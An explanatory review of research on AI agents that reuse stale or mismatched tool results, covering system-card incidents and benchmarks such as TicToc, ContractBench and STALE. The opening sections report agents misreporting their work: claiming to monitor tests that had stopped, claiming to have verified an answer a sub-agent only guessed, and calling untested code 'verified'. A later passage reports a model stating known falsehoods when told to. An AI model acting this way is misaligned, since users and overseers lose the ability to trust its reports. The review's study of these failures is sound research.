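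Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes failures from real work, which people flagged in a sample of about 5,600 internal sessions. In one session, an engineer asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes and fix them until they passed their automated tests. The engineer then found a problem that Claude hadn't reported. Claude explained that its passing test result was stale, because the tests had run before another change was added to the shared code.

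Later in the same session, Claude started separate processes to monitor the tests. They stopped after one check, but Claude kept telling the engineer that it was watching. When Claude checked the tests itself, it got mismatched output because it read a source that didn't contain the results it needed, so it described failed tests as pending. Claude had saved a note about how to monitor the tests properly, but it repeated the mistake several times. More than a thousand turns later, the engineer asked whether it was really watching, and Claude admitted that it wasn't.

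In another session, a new search made the answer worse. A researcher wanted to know which model had written a set of transcripts. The accompanying notes named Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researcher had doubts and told Claude to check the record of a particular run. Claude assigned the job to a second agent, which couldn't settle the question from that record and guessed Opus 4.7. Claude checked a few side details, then said it had itself verified that the model was Opus 4.7. A colleague later confirmed that it was Haiku 4.5.

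The notes were right and the new lookup was inconclusive. Claude could still have given a good answer by reporting both facts, but it left out the second agent's uncertainty.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, draws on 886 everyday uses within the company. In one, an engineer released a change to a live service and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude searched the logs for one type of error, found none, and reported that the release looked healthy. An hour later it still saw no reason to reverse the change. By the time Claude recognized its mistake, 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names.

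The search correctly returned a count of zero for the one error name that Claude entered. A mismatch like this is especially hard to notice because an empty result contains no details to compare with the question, whereas a list of cars may include a town that reveals the mistake.

Claude later reported an unrelated alert as part of the same incident. The alert had fired at 21:34, about three and a half minutes before the change took effect, so the change couldn't have caused it. A second agent had said that the alert came about four minutes before the change, and Claude repeated this without considering what it implied. When the engineer questioned this error, Claude compared the times and withdrew the claim. The suspicious users in COMPASS had no such effect, perhaps because they gave the agent nothing specific to check.

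Two more sessions show Claude using a check as evidence for something that it didn't test:

- Claude edited a program that reports revenue and told the user that it was "verified end-to-end". It had only checked the program's structure and settings, and had never run it. The program failed as soon as the user ran it.
- Claude ran a script to translate a set of safety test prompts into six languages. The code changed after that run, but Claude still described the final version as "verified by tonight's run". The engineer had to press it to run the final code.

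The second example involves a stale output in an otherwise ordinary session. Anthropic chose it as typical because an automated grader had scored the value of the session's work near the middle. This error was easier for the agent to catch than an outdated fare would be, because a change to the code is a clear reason to rerun the test, while an agent can't see an airline change its prices.

### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

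The two system cards describe ten failures in detail, but in none of them did an agent note that its search had the wrong date and then answer from it anyway. The closest case is the alert, where the text Claude passed on included the time, but the published excerpts don't show that Claude noticed the conflict before the engineer raised it.

Anthropic tested Claude models on data analysis tasks with planted flaws and said the main failure was that a model noticed a questionable method but reported the resulting numbers anyway. The testers gave Claude some data and either supplied a small program to analyze it or asked Claude to write one. A few of the measurements were faulty, and a supplied program might handle them badly, for example by recording a broken measurement as zero, which distorts an average. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially prone to reporting the numbers despite noticing the problem.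 Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never reported a false number in the test.

Opus 4.8 also did well in related tests. One used deliberately misleading code, in which a function might silently limit a value that another function passed to it. To answer correctly, the model had to trace the value through several files instead of guessing from the names. Opus 4.7 answered incorrectly 25% of the time, and Opus 4.8 made no errors. In another test, Opus 4.8 had to summarize a partly failed coding session and left out important failures 3.7% of the time.

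Anthropic calls these "toy" evaluations and warns that they are much shorter than the sessions in which such failures are most likely. Its own cases support the warning. The model that never reported a false number in the short test wrongly claimed, in a session of more than 2,700 turns, to be watching the code changes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a newer model released in September, reports mixed results. In automated tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous Claude models to ignore explicit constraints, imagine inputs it hadn't received or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a developer instructed it to state something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low.

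### How common the error is

The sample of 886 everyday uses provides the closest available estimate of how often these errors occur. Claude stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 uses (4.6%) and reported work as done or verified when it wasn't in 16 (1.8%). Given sampling error alone, the true rate for the first category could be from about 3% to 6%. Both categories are broader than the reuse of old or mismatched results. The first includes guesses Claude made without any search, and the second includes claims about tests it never ran.

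The figures could also be too low. The Claude model that screened the sessions was told to find clear problems that a competent employee would avoid, so it could miss answers that look competent but are based on the wrong search. In several of the published cases, the error was discovered only because an engineer questioned it or a program failed. A traveler who receives a fare for the wrong day may get no such warning before trying to book.

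Anthropic's engineers also don't represent ordinary users. They give agents long technical jobs with many opportunities for error, but they know enough to challenge a doubtful answer. The benchmark tasks aren't typical either, because researchers chose them to be demanding. Someone asking a chatbot about opening hours sets fewer conditions than a user in Online-Mind2Web or COMPASS.

Estimating how often these errors occur in ordinary use would require a random sample of conversations in which the agent used a tool. Reviewers would have to compare each search's arguments with the user's question, which they could do from the trajectory. To find stale outputs, they would also need to know what the tool would have returned when the agent answered. Repeating the search days later wouldn't show this, so the system would have to run a second search when the agent answered and save the result.

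## Experiments in which time passes before the answer

In an experiment, researchers can control how much time passes between the search and the agent's answer. In some designs they also decide when a value changes, so they know without a second search whether an old result is still right.

### TicToc: pauses in a conversation

Cheng and colleagues built TicToc, a set of conversations in which an agent has already used a tool. After a pause, the user asks a question that the old output could answer, and the agent must answer directly or call a tool. They wrote 76 scenarios and sorted them by how quickly the information changes. In 29 it changes slowly or never, as with airport codes. In 25 it changes from time to time, as with hotel rates, and in 22 it can change within seconds or minutes, as with live auction prices.

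In most scenarios, the agent can only look things up. The user might repeat an earlier question, compare two items from earlier searches, ask about one item on a list, or ask for a calculation. In the others, the agent can also act, such as by reserving a parking space. In these scenarios, the user might retry a failed request, ask whether a booking is still valid, repeat a request that already succeeded, or ask for more places than are left.

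The researchers wrote examples of each type, and GPT-4o produced variations. GPT-4.1 and then human reviewers removed conversations in which the user hinted at a new search or the earlier output lacked something needed for the answer. That left 1,864 conversations. The researchers gave each one three sets of timestamps, which differ only in the pause before the last question. The average pause depends on the scenario:

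| How quickly the information changes | Short pause | Medium pause | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly or never | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| From time to time | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Within seconds or minutes | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

Students and paid online workers then voted on what the agent should do. A vote of 0 meant "answer directly", 3 meant "call a tool", and 1 and 2 meant the voter leaned toward one of these but was unsure. Each of the 5,592 versions received at least five votes. The researchers dropped the 46% of versions with an average between 0.5 and 2.5, on which people were unsure or disagreed. TicToc therefore covers only the 3,016 clear cases.

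Agreement among the voters was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The instructions probably helped, because they gave the examples of stock prices, which may need fetching again within seconds or minutes, and a list of United Nations members, which might need it once a year. TicToc has scenarios about both. The researchers also discarded surveys in which someone repeatedly wanted a new search after a short pause but not after a long one.

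### The normalized alignment rate

Let *a* be the share of cases where people wanted a tool call and the model made one. Let *b* be the share of cases where people wanted a direct answer but the model called a tool anyway. The normalized alignment rate is the average of the model's success in the two groups:

½[*a* + (1 − *b*)] = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

An agent scores 50% if it always searches (*a* = *b* = 1), never searches (*a* = *b* = 0), or decides by tossing a coin. To score higher, it has to call tools more often when people want it to than when they don't. A score of 65% means the two rates differ by 30 percentage points.

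Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because the groups differ in size (1,112 and 1,904). An agent that always made the choice people preferred in the larger group would have been right 63% of the time without considering how much time had passed.

It isn't certain whether people more often preferred a tool call or a direct answer. Cheng and colleagues write that people preferred a tool call in 1,112 cases, with average votes below 0.5, and a direct answer in 1,904 cases, with averages above 2.5. But a vote of 0 meant a direct answer, and their training formula uses the scale the same way, so either the cut-offs or the counts are swapped in the text.

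The slip probably didn't affect the scores. The normalized rate gives the groups equal weight, so their sizes don't matter. If the scoring program had confused the groups, it would have turned every score *x* into 1 − *x*, and good advice about when to search would have lowered the scores. The scores of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, rose substantially when the researchers gave them such advice.

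### Models made little use of the clock

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models tested scored just above 55%. This was expected, because the three versions of each conversation are then identical and a consistent model has to make the same choice in all of them. If people wanted a direct answer after three minutes but a new search after three days, the model would get one of the two wrong.

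In the more informative test, every message had a timestamp. OpenAI's models and some of the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often, including when people wanted a direct answer. The timestamps seem to have made them more cautious in general without helping them judge when caution was useful.

Difficulty subtracting dates doesn't explain the low scores. When the researchers stated the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better than with timestamps alone. The few that improved gained at most 4 points.

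The models called tools more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar pauses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models treat the number of messages as a rough sign of how much time has passed. An agent that worked this way might search again after ten quick messages but not after a week without messages.

Six Qwen3 models rarely mentioned time in their written reasoning. Timestamps appeared in 1 to 3% of the traces, and words such as "hour" or "date" in 9 to 16%. The models may have considered time without mentioning it, but reasoning also barely improved their scores. TIMEBench, another test described in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), gives an agent credit for noticing elapsed time in either its reasoning or its reply, but an agent can notice the time and still not act on it.

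The smaller Qwen3 models sometimes didn't follow their own reasoning. In 25% of all cases, the model with 1.7 billion parameters concluded that it should answer directly but then called a tool. These cases accounted for 61% of its unwanted calls. The largest of the six models did this in 2% of cases.

The low scores are more striking because a crude rule, searching again after any pause of an hour or more, would probably have done well. This rule would match most people's intuitions about most of the pauses in the table. It would go wrong mainly when slow-changing information was days old or fast-changing information was minutes old.

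### A reminder and preference training

The researchers first tried a short reminder: "Note that the environment may be dynamic. Be aware of the time elapsed." It had little or no effect. They then tried a longer prompt with worked examples. In one example, a houseplant's soil can't dry out in five minutes, so there is no need to measure the moisture again, but it will have dried somewhat after four days. The longer prompt helped o3 and o4-mini, but most other models gained little or nothing from it.

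Training worked much better. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. Cheng and colleagues used the votes to choose the better response, and required a larger margin between the two when the vote was clearer. If *S* is the average vote, the required margin was |*S* − 1.5|, which is zero for a tie and 1.5 for a unanimous vote.

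Researchers trained five open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on 50 TicToc scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly, so small models can learn to use elapsed time. But the researchers drew the pauses from the same ranges in training and testing, so the models may have learned how long a pause people tolerate in TicToc without learning how quickly different facts change.

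Cheng and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its scores shouldn't be read as estimates for current agents. Tests of newer models, described below, use other designs.

### ContractBench: links and tokens that expire

Some tool outputs expire. A cloud storage service, for example, may let an agent download a private file through a signed link that expires after a few minutes. The link also fails if the agent changes a single character of the signed part. In *CONTRACTBENCH*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use such links, login tokens and similar artifacts in time and copy them exactly.

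Suppose a server issues an artifact at time *t*₀ with a lifetime of *τ*, and the agent submits its copy at time *t*₁. The submission is valid only if

*t*₀ ≤ *t*₁ < *t*₀ + *τ*

and the copy also passes an integrity check. In most cases the check compares cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any character does. An agent can fail in either way alone, by sending a perfect copy too late or a damaged copy on time.

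A virtual clock keeps the time, so a slow network can't make an agent miss a deadline. In one example, the agent receives three links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. The agent can download all three in time by starting with the shortest-lived link and finishing at 8, 16 and 24 seconds. If it leaves that link until last, the link expires before the download starts at 16 seconds. The agent has to plan ahead, whereas in TicToc it only has to judge the age of something it already has.

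Of the 33 tasks, 4 mainly test timing, 5 mainly test exact copying and 24 combine the two. A program grades each run from the server's log of requests, not the agent's own account of what it did. The researchers wrote a solution to every task to confirm that it could be done. They ran each of the 38 models three times on every task, for a total of 99 runs per model.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 77.8%. The table shows it alongside three versions of GPT-5, with averages for the timing and copying tasks calculated from the published task results:

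| Model | All 33 tasks | 4 timing tasks | 5 copying tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 58% | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% | 33% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 50% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 75% | 100% |

GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in later training, because GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share the same base model. GPT-5.2 recovered overall, but it passed 6 of 12 runs on the timing tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5. A difference of one run means little, but GPT-5.2's higher total isn't evidence that it had become better with deadlines.

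One of the timing tasks also tests whether an agent will wait. The server limits how many requests the agent may send, and the agent has to wait for the limit to reset. Retrying too soon is a timing error that doesn't involve old information. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all three runs, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed all of theirs.

Many of the lowest scores came from problems unrelated to expiry. All the base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, scored zero because they couldn't make proper tool calls. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model could make them, but gave up after one or two failed attempts.

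### How many failures come from expiry

The grading program gives each failed run one main label. Four labels concern timing: the artifact expired before use, the agent exceeded a request limit, it called a service during scheduled downtime, or it tried to update a record using an outdated version. Nine others, grouped under integrity, include altered tokens, missing fields and wrong values.

For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, expiry was the most common cause of failure. GPT-5.1 failed mostly for other reasons. Of its 51 failures, 21 involved a wrong value and 4 an altered token. The researchers later had it retry 42 of its failures, and 9 of those were cases of expiry. The rarer labels, which include outdated versions, together made up 12 of the 42.

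These counts don't fully separate late artifacts from damaged ones. "Wrong value" covers any required field with an incorrect value, so only the 4 altered tokens clearly involve damage to text that the agent should have copied. If a run contains several errors, the program records only the most severe. It ranks expiry above a wrong value, so a run with both would count as expiry.

Agents had little trouble with outdated versions in the one task designed around them. In that task, the server attaches a version tag to a record, and the agent has to use the current tag. All the Claude and GPT models with published task results, including GPT-4o, passed every run. A version tag lets an agent easily tell old data from new, but a list of fares usually has no such marker.

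In the retry experiment, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 6 of the 42 cases with no hint, 8 when it was told the right label, and 5 when it was told a wrong one. The three-case difference between right and wrong labels is weak evidence that labels help. In the 9 expiry cases, it succeeded twice with the right label and twice with no hint. An agent that learns it was late still needs a new link and a better plan, which the label doesn't provide.

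### Human preference and a server's rule

TicToc and ContractBench measure success differently, so an agent could do well on one and badly on the other. TicToc suits everyday questions, where no one has set an expiry time and the agent must judge whether to check again. But its conversations stop before any new search, so nobody knows whether the old value was still right. An agent that reuses a hotel rate after three days counts as wrong if people wanted a new search, even if that search would have returned the same rate.

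The voters also didn't see how much time or money a search would take or how much harm an error would do, both of which affect when an agent should search again. In scenarios where the agent can act, a tool call can take an action instead of refreshing information. If a user repeats a booking request that already succeeded, a second call might book the same thing twice.

ContractBench has an exact answer for every run because the server sets the deadline. But the server also rejects late submissions, so the agent learns that something is wrong, whereas an agent that quotes a traveler yesterday's fare gets no such message.

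A server's deadline also may not match the moment when information becomes wrong. A link can expire while the file behind it stays the same, and a price can change while a login token is still valid. Zheng, Long and colleagues make a similar point about version checks in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). An agent might read that a data snapshot is approved for release, and then someone adds an audit note or a quality check fails. Either event gives the record a new version number, so a version check stops the agent, but only the failed quality check makes the release unsafe.

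*ChurnBench* (2026) measures staleness more directly. It keeps a full history of changing business data, so a program can look up the true value at the time the agent retrieved its information. If a wrong answer would have been right at that time, the cause is old information; otherwise, the cause is the agent's reasoning.

Neither TicToc nor ContractBench tests cases where the earlier search was for the wrong condition. TicToc's reviewers removed conversations in which the earlier output didn't contain what the last question needed. The scoring also accepts any attempt to call a tool, even with incorrect arguments. In the flight example, an agent that searched for 4 March again would be scored as making the right choice.

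ContractBench's formal rule covers only the time of use and whether the copy is exact. An agent that promptly used an exact copy of a link to the wrong file would satisfy it. Other checks in some tasks may catch this mistake, but the benchmark isn't designed to measure it.

### Newer models, when a value changes mid-task

In experiments from October 2026, researchers changed a value after the agent had seen it and then checked the result against the current value, so they didn't have to rely on votes or deadlines. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated workplace with two tasks.

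In the first, an agent uses email, a calendar and a booking website to arrange a clinic appointment. The clinic session's location changes after the agent has viewed it, with no announcement, and the agent can return to the original page at any time. Claude Opus 5 made a correct booking in:

- 0 of 16 cases when the confirmation page showed nothing extra
- 2 of 16 when the page showed a reminder to check and a link to the record
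- 15 of 16 when the page also showed the current location.

Opus 5 followed the link in only one of the 16 cases with a reminder. Showing the location helped far more, perhaps because it contradicted what the agent had read earlier, or because it saved the agent some steps. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The second task was to approve an insurance claim. The correct payment was the amount claimed minus the deductible, up to the policy's limit, which changed after the agent had read it. With no further information, Opus 5 looked up the policy again every time and was right in all 10 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was right once and used the old limit in the other nine. When the approval page showed the current policy, Sonnet 5 was right in 9 of 10 cases, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0 correct cases to 5.

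Opus 5 never caught the change in one task and always caught it in the other. This may be partly because the instructions for the insurance task mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while those for the clinic task gave no similar cue. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The samples are small, with one run for each case and condition.

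Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested changes to files. They took 40 questions that require facts from several documents and altered a key sentence in the files. As soon as the agent had read the altered sentence, the test software restored the original. The agent was then right only if it gave the answer supported by the restored file. All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the files never changed. With the change, they did much worse:

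| Model | Correct with no notice | Correct with an alert that the file had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The alert helped mainly when the agent went back to the file. After an alert, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases in which it read the file again, and in 6 of the 22 in which it didn't. The cases weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

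The results with no notice may understate how often the models relied on old text, because a model could sometimes have known the right answer from its training. The questions come from a public dataset about real people and places, and the restored sentence was the true one.

Those results don't show poor judgment, however, because the agent had just read the file and had no reason to think it had changed. Rereading it would normally be a waste, though failing to do so after an alert is harder to excuse.

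Other recent tests also find that current agents have trouble when their surroundings change. In *Words to World* (2026), agents controlled devices in a simulated home that changed as they worked. Claude Code with Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 8 with each of two models. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed the commands that agents had learned to use and counted calls to commands that no longer worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 2.38 such calls per task, the newer Sonnet 5 made 2.33, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. As in ContractBench, the agent could at least tell from the failed calls that its information was out of date.

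Outside experiments, web search results seldom change so quickly. *TwinHash* (2026) reports that 28.6% of queries returned different results after 65 days, but that 97% of searches repeated within a single task returned identical ones. If results changed at a steady rate over the 65 days, 3% would change in about six days, so the differences within a task probably come mostly from variation in the search engine and not from new facts. Live fares and scores may change much faster than these averages, but for most web searches the age of a result is a minor risk within one task and a larger one when the user returns weeks later.

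## Experiments in which the agent notices the change and still uses the old record

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues) tested whether agents change their advice when a user returns to a conversation after several weeks and asks about plans for an appointment that has already passed. Most of the models looked up the date and wrote in their reasoning that the appointment was over, but many of their answers still told the user to get ready for it.

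### An appointment in the past

In the study's main example, a user has a health check on 6 May 2026. The agent's notes, from a conversation on 1 March, list the time and the instructions to fast, bring a confirmation form and rest early. They also include the user's plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow. On 5 June the user comes back and asks how to plan the evening.

The booking record is not a stale output as defined earlier, because a new lookup would return the same date. But the agent's advice should still change once that date, 6 May, has passed. It should stop helping the user prepare and remember that it doesn't know whether the user attended, missed or moved the appointment.

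The researchers wrote conversations about 19 kinds of event, including visa interviews, thesis defenses and driving tests. They kept the notes and the user's situation fixed and moved a simulated clock to 15 days or 1 day before the event, or to 30 or 120 days after it. They collected 940 responses from five models, and supplied the date in five ways:

| Condition | How the agent can learn the date | Responses | Treated a past event as upcoming |
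|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | By calling a clock tool | 210 | 73 of 124 |
| Delivered | The user's message includes the date and time | 210 | 32 of 132 |
| Forced | The context already contains a clock call and its result | 190 | 48 of 188 |
| Relation | A note gives both dates and says whether the event has passed | 190 | 0 of 189 |
| User reference | The user asks for advice as of a named date | 140 | 0 of 69 |

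The last column includes only answers that came after the event and that the judge could label. In the user-reference condition, all of these answers came 30 days after the event.

Four of the five models could do simple date arithmetic, so that wasn't the obstacle for them. When the researchers gave them the dates and asked direct questions, such as whether an event was still to come, each got at least 69 of 70 right. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, got 13 of 14 questions about whether a date was in the past wrong.

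### Noticing the date and ignoring it

In the natural condition, the same four models called the clock in 157 of 168 responses. When the user's message already gave the date, they called it in only 30 of 168, so they could usually tell when they needed it. The fifth model called the clock in 1 of 42 responses.

After the event had passed, agents still treated it as upcoming in 42 of the 92 answers they gave after calling a clock, and in 31 of the 32 they gave without calling one.

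Four of the models show their reasoning. The Qwen3 models in TicToc rarely mentioned time in theirs, but these models nearly always did. Across the natural, delivered and forced conditions, 342 of 346 reasoning traces said that the date had passed. In 116 of the 346 cases, the trace said so and the answer still treated the event as upcoming. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Treated the event as upcoming after a clock call | Noted the past date in reasoning but ignored it in the answer |
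|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 84 |
| hy3 | 3 of 24 | 5 of 87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 19 of 23 | 53 of 88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 of 24 | 58 of 87 |

In the health-check conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked the clock and reasoned that 6 May was a month ago, but still advised the user to write down the appointment time, check the clinic's location, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. Given the same notes and clock reading, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped the old plan and asked which upcoming event the user wanted to plan for. The study can't show which difference between these two closely related models is responsible.

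In 16 other answers, the user could see the contradiction because the answer said the date had passed and then recommended preparing for the event.

The 116 cases may not all be failures to act on a conclusion. A program searched the traces for phrases meaning that the date had passed, and a model can write such a phrase without concluding that the preparation is pointless. It might note the date, then return to the notes and decide to repeat the plan in them. The answer would then follow from the last step of the reasoning, and the mistake would be in the reasoning itself.

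Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, describes two relevant possibilities. In "reasoning reversal", the answer differs from the conclusion reached in the reasoning. In "reasoning abandonment", the answer doesn't reflect a specific consideration raised in the reasoning. The returning-user study doesn't separate them. Santano also warns that written reasoning may not show the process that produced the answer, so even reasoning that is consistent with the answer can't establish why a model answered as it did.

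All the conversations in the returning-user study are synthetic and in Chinese, and none of the five models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A language model labeled the answers, and a second model from a different family agreed with it in 366 of 379 cases about whether an answer treated the event as upcoming. Answers also vary between runs. When the researchers repeated 48 of the tests, the label stayed the same every time in 35 of them. That much variation could obscure small differences, but not the difference between 0 of 21 and 20 of 24.

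### What supplying the date changed

The researchers measured the effect of each condition by pairing answers from the same model about the same event. Putting the date in the user's message cut the number of answers that treated a past event as upcoming from 71 to 28 across 118 pairs. Inserting a clock result cut it from 73 to 32 across 124 pairs, and stating the relation between the dates cut it from 73 to 0 across 123 pairs.

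Part of the improvement came from qwen3-vl-plus, which never called the clock after an event had passed. Inserting a clock result reduced its errors from 25 to 0 in 26 pairs. Among the other models, the same change reduced errors from 48 to 32 out of 98. DeepSeek-V4-Flash only improved from 21 to 19 errors out of 25, because inserting a clock result does little for a model that would have called the clock anyway.

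The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is working out whether the event has passed. This is doubtful, because their traces show that the models had already worked it out in nearly every case. The user-reference condition also eliminated the error without stating any relation; it only named a date and asked for advice as of that date. Both conditions may have worked because they made the date part of the task, which made the model less likely to treat it as background. Placing a note that states the relation somewhere less prominent would help to test this.

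Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, also found that resolving a conflict in advance works well. They tested four small Qwen3 models on tasks such as booking a meeting room when an authoritative calendar entry and an old note named different rooms. Adding metadata improved accuracy for all four, but mainly for the two larger models. When the researchers resolved the conflict beforehand, all four were almost always right.

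The same experiments show that attention to dates can also lead a model to use an outdated record. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain outdated note, but it followed the note every time at the strongest of three settings that made it seem more current. Preferring the newer of two records is normally sensible, but here the model relied on a false date. Its error differs from that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which failed to act on a correct date.

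### Assuming that the event took place

Removing one error may have exposed another. In the relation condition, 102 of 189 answers (54%) contained words associated with having completed the event, although the agent had no evidence that the user had done so. A user who missed the health check needs to book another one, and an agent that assumes the check is done won't suggest doing so.

The 54% comes from a program that flagged particular words. The program would also have caught a careful phrase such as "if you have already had the check-up", so the figure is not an error rate.

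The judge also rated whether the advice was suitable. In the natural condition, after a clock call, it rejected all 41 answers that treated the old event as upcoming, because the scoring rules reject any preparation for a past appointment. It accepted 41 of the 47 answers that had dropped the event. It rejected the other six for only asking which event the user meant, although the rules list such a question as acceptable and the judge accepted one from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the health-check case. These ratings are therefore less reliable than the counts of answers that treated a past event as upcoming.

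### Three proposed mechanisms

The researchers suggest three reasons why a model revives an expired plan. None of their conditions isolates any of the three.

The first proposed mechanism is that the model reads "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as if the user had just written them. The health-check answer fits this, since it repeats the March plan almost word for word. The researchers also cite the forced condition, in which errors rose from 18 of 93 answers after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days. But "tonight" in a note from March is just as outdated after 30 days as after 120, so the mechanism doesn't predict a rise. In the natural condition, errors barely rose, from 34 of 55 answers after 30 days to 35 after 120. Replacing "tonight" with a calendar date in the notes would be a better test.

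Another suggestion is that training to be helpful pushes the model to offer a concrete plan, and the old checklist is the most concrete thing available. Many wrong answers did contain detailed checklists. But the pressure to help can't be enough to cause the error, because the error disappeared in the relation condition, which kept both the checklist and the open-ended question. The pressure might still contribute when a model gives the date little weight. Removing the checklist or asking a narrower question could test this.

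The last proposal is that models call the clock as a routine first step and then write the answer from older text. The simplest version of this conflicts with the traces. In 104 of the 105 traces that followed a clock call after the event, the models wrote that the date had passed, so they had at least used the reading to work that out. Two of the models often made the error even when the user's message gave the date and clock calls were rare. The researchers also suggest that separate parts of the network handle tool calls and answer planning, but they didn't examine any model's internal activity.

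All three mechanisms therefore remain conjecture. The data support the narrower claim that when these models make the error, they have usually already obtained the date and mentioned it.

### Similar gaps in other tasks

Agents also fail to act on what they have found in cases that don't involve dates. In experiments with planted errors, for example, some agents question a wrong tool output in their reasoning and then repeat it.

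Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, affected the weekly figures, and before each order the agent had to write down what it thought was happening. Each model identified 84 to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Two still did worse overall than a fixed ordering rule that ignored the warning signs. Those two ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, so they may have overreacted and spent too much on protection.

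*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) studied agents that came across solutions to their tasks. In one test environment, documentation for a command that returns the complete solution appeared in over 90% of attempts, but agents used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating, so this is weaker evidence that agents fail to use information.

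Reasoning helps with some of these gaps. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared how often a model correctly judged that it needed a tool but didn't call one with how often it did the reverse. In tasks that always required a tool, the first mismatch was more common by 42.6 percentage points for one version of a Qwen3 model, but by only 2 points for a version trained to reason. The returning-user results are compatible with this, since the reasoning models there reliably made the tool call and went wrong only after getting the result.

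### STALE: when new information undermines an old fact

In the returning-user study, nothing in the notes changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when later messages imply that something an assistant knows about its user is no longer true. The benchmark covers facts about people, not search results, but the problem is similar because the assistant has both old and new text in its context and must base its answer on the new text.

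Each of the 400 scenarios contains 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens in total. One session establishes a fact, and a later one undermines it without saying so. The change can take two forms:

- In a direct invalidation, both messages concern the same attribute. A user who has described Seattle as home later talks about getting the power and water connected at a Portland apartment.
- In a propagated invalidation, a change in one attribute undermines another. A user says they cycle to work every day, and later mentions a broken leg.

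The researchers asked the model three questions about each scenario, each in a separate call. For the cyclist, the recognition question is whether the user still commutes by bike. The false-premise question is a request for a new cycling route to work, as if the user still commuted by bike. In the application question, the user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there, without mentioning the bike or the leg.

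The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. Each pair of scores in the table gives direct invalidation first and propagated invalidation second.

| System | Recognition | False premise | Application | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
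| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

CUPMem is a memory system that the same researchers built. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may score higher.

### Separating knowing from applying

If a model recognizes a change in a share *A* of scenarios and applies it in a share *B*, it recognizes the change without applying it in at least *A* − *B* of all scenarios. For direct invalidation, this minimum is 37% for Qwen3.5-27B and 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

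The second figure may be too high, because the judging model rejected 7 of the 42 application answers that human reviewers accepted. If it wrongly rejected Gemini's correct application answers at the same rate, Gemini's true application score would be about 85%, and the gap would shrink from 21 points to 7. The reviewers didn't check any answers from Qwen3.5-27B, but the same correction would still leave it with a gap of about 29 points.

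Agents also don't always need to recognize a change to give advice that fits it. For propagated changes, GPT-5.4 scored 17% on application and 9% on recognition. Some good advice may fit the new situation by luck. For example, an assistant might suggest a taxi to a cyclist with a broken leg without considering the injury.

The false-premise question caused the most failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92% of direct changes when asked, but resisted the outdated premise in only 30% of cases. The model may have deferred to the question, or it may have taken the question as newer evidence that the user was cycling again. That inference would have some basis, but a careful assistant would still mention the conflict. The same failure could occur with search results if a user's follow-up question assumes an old fare is still available.

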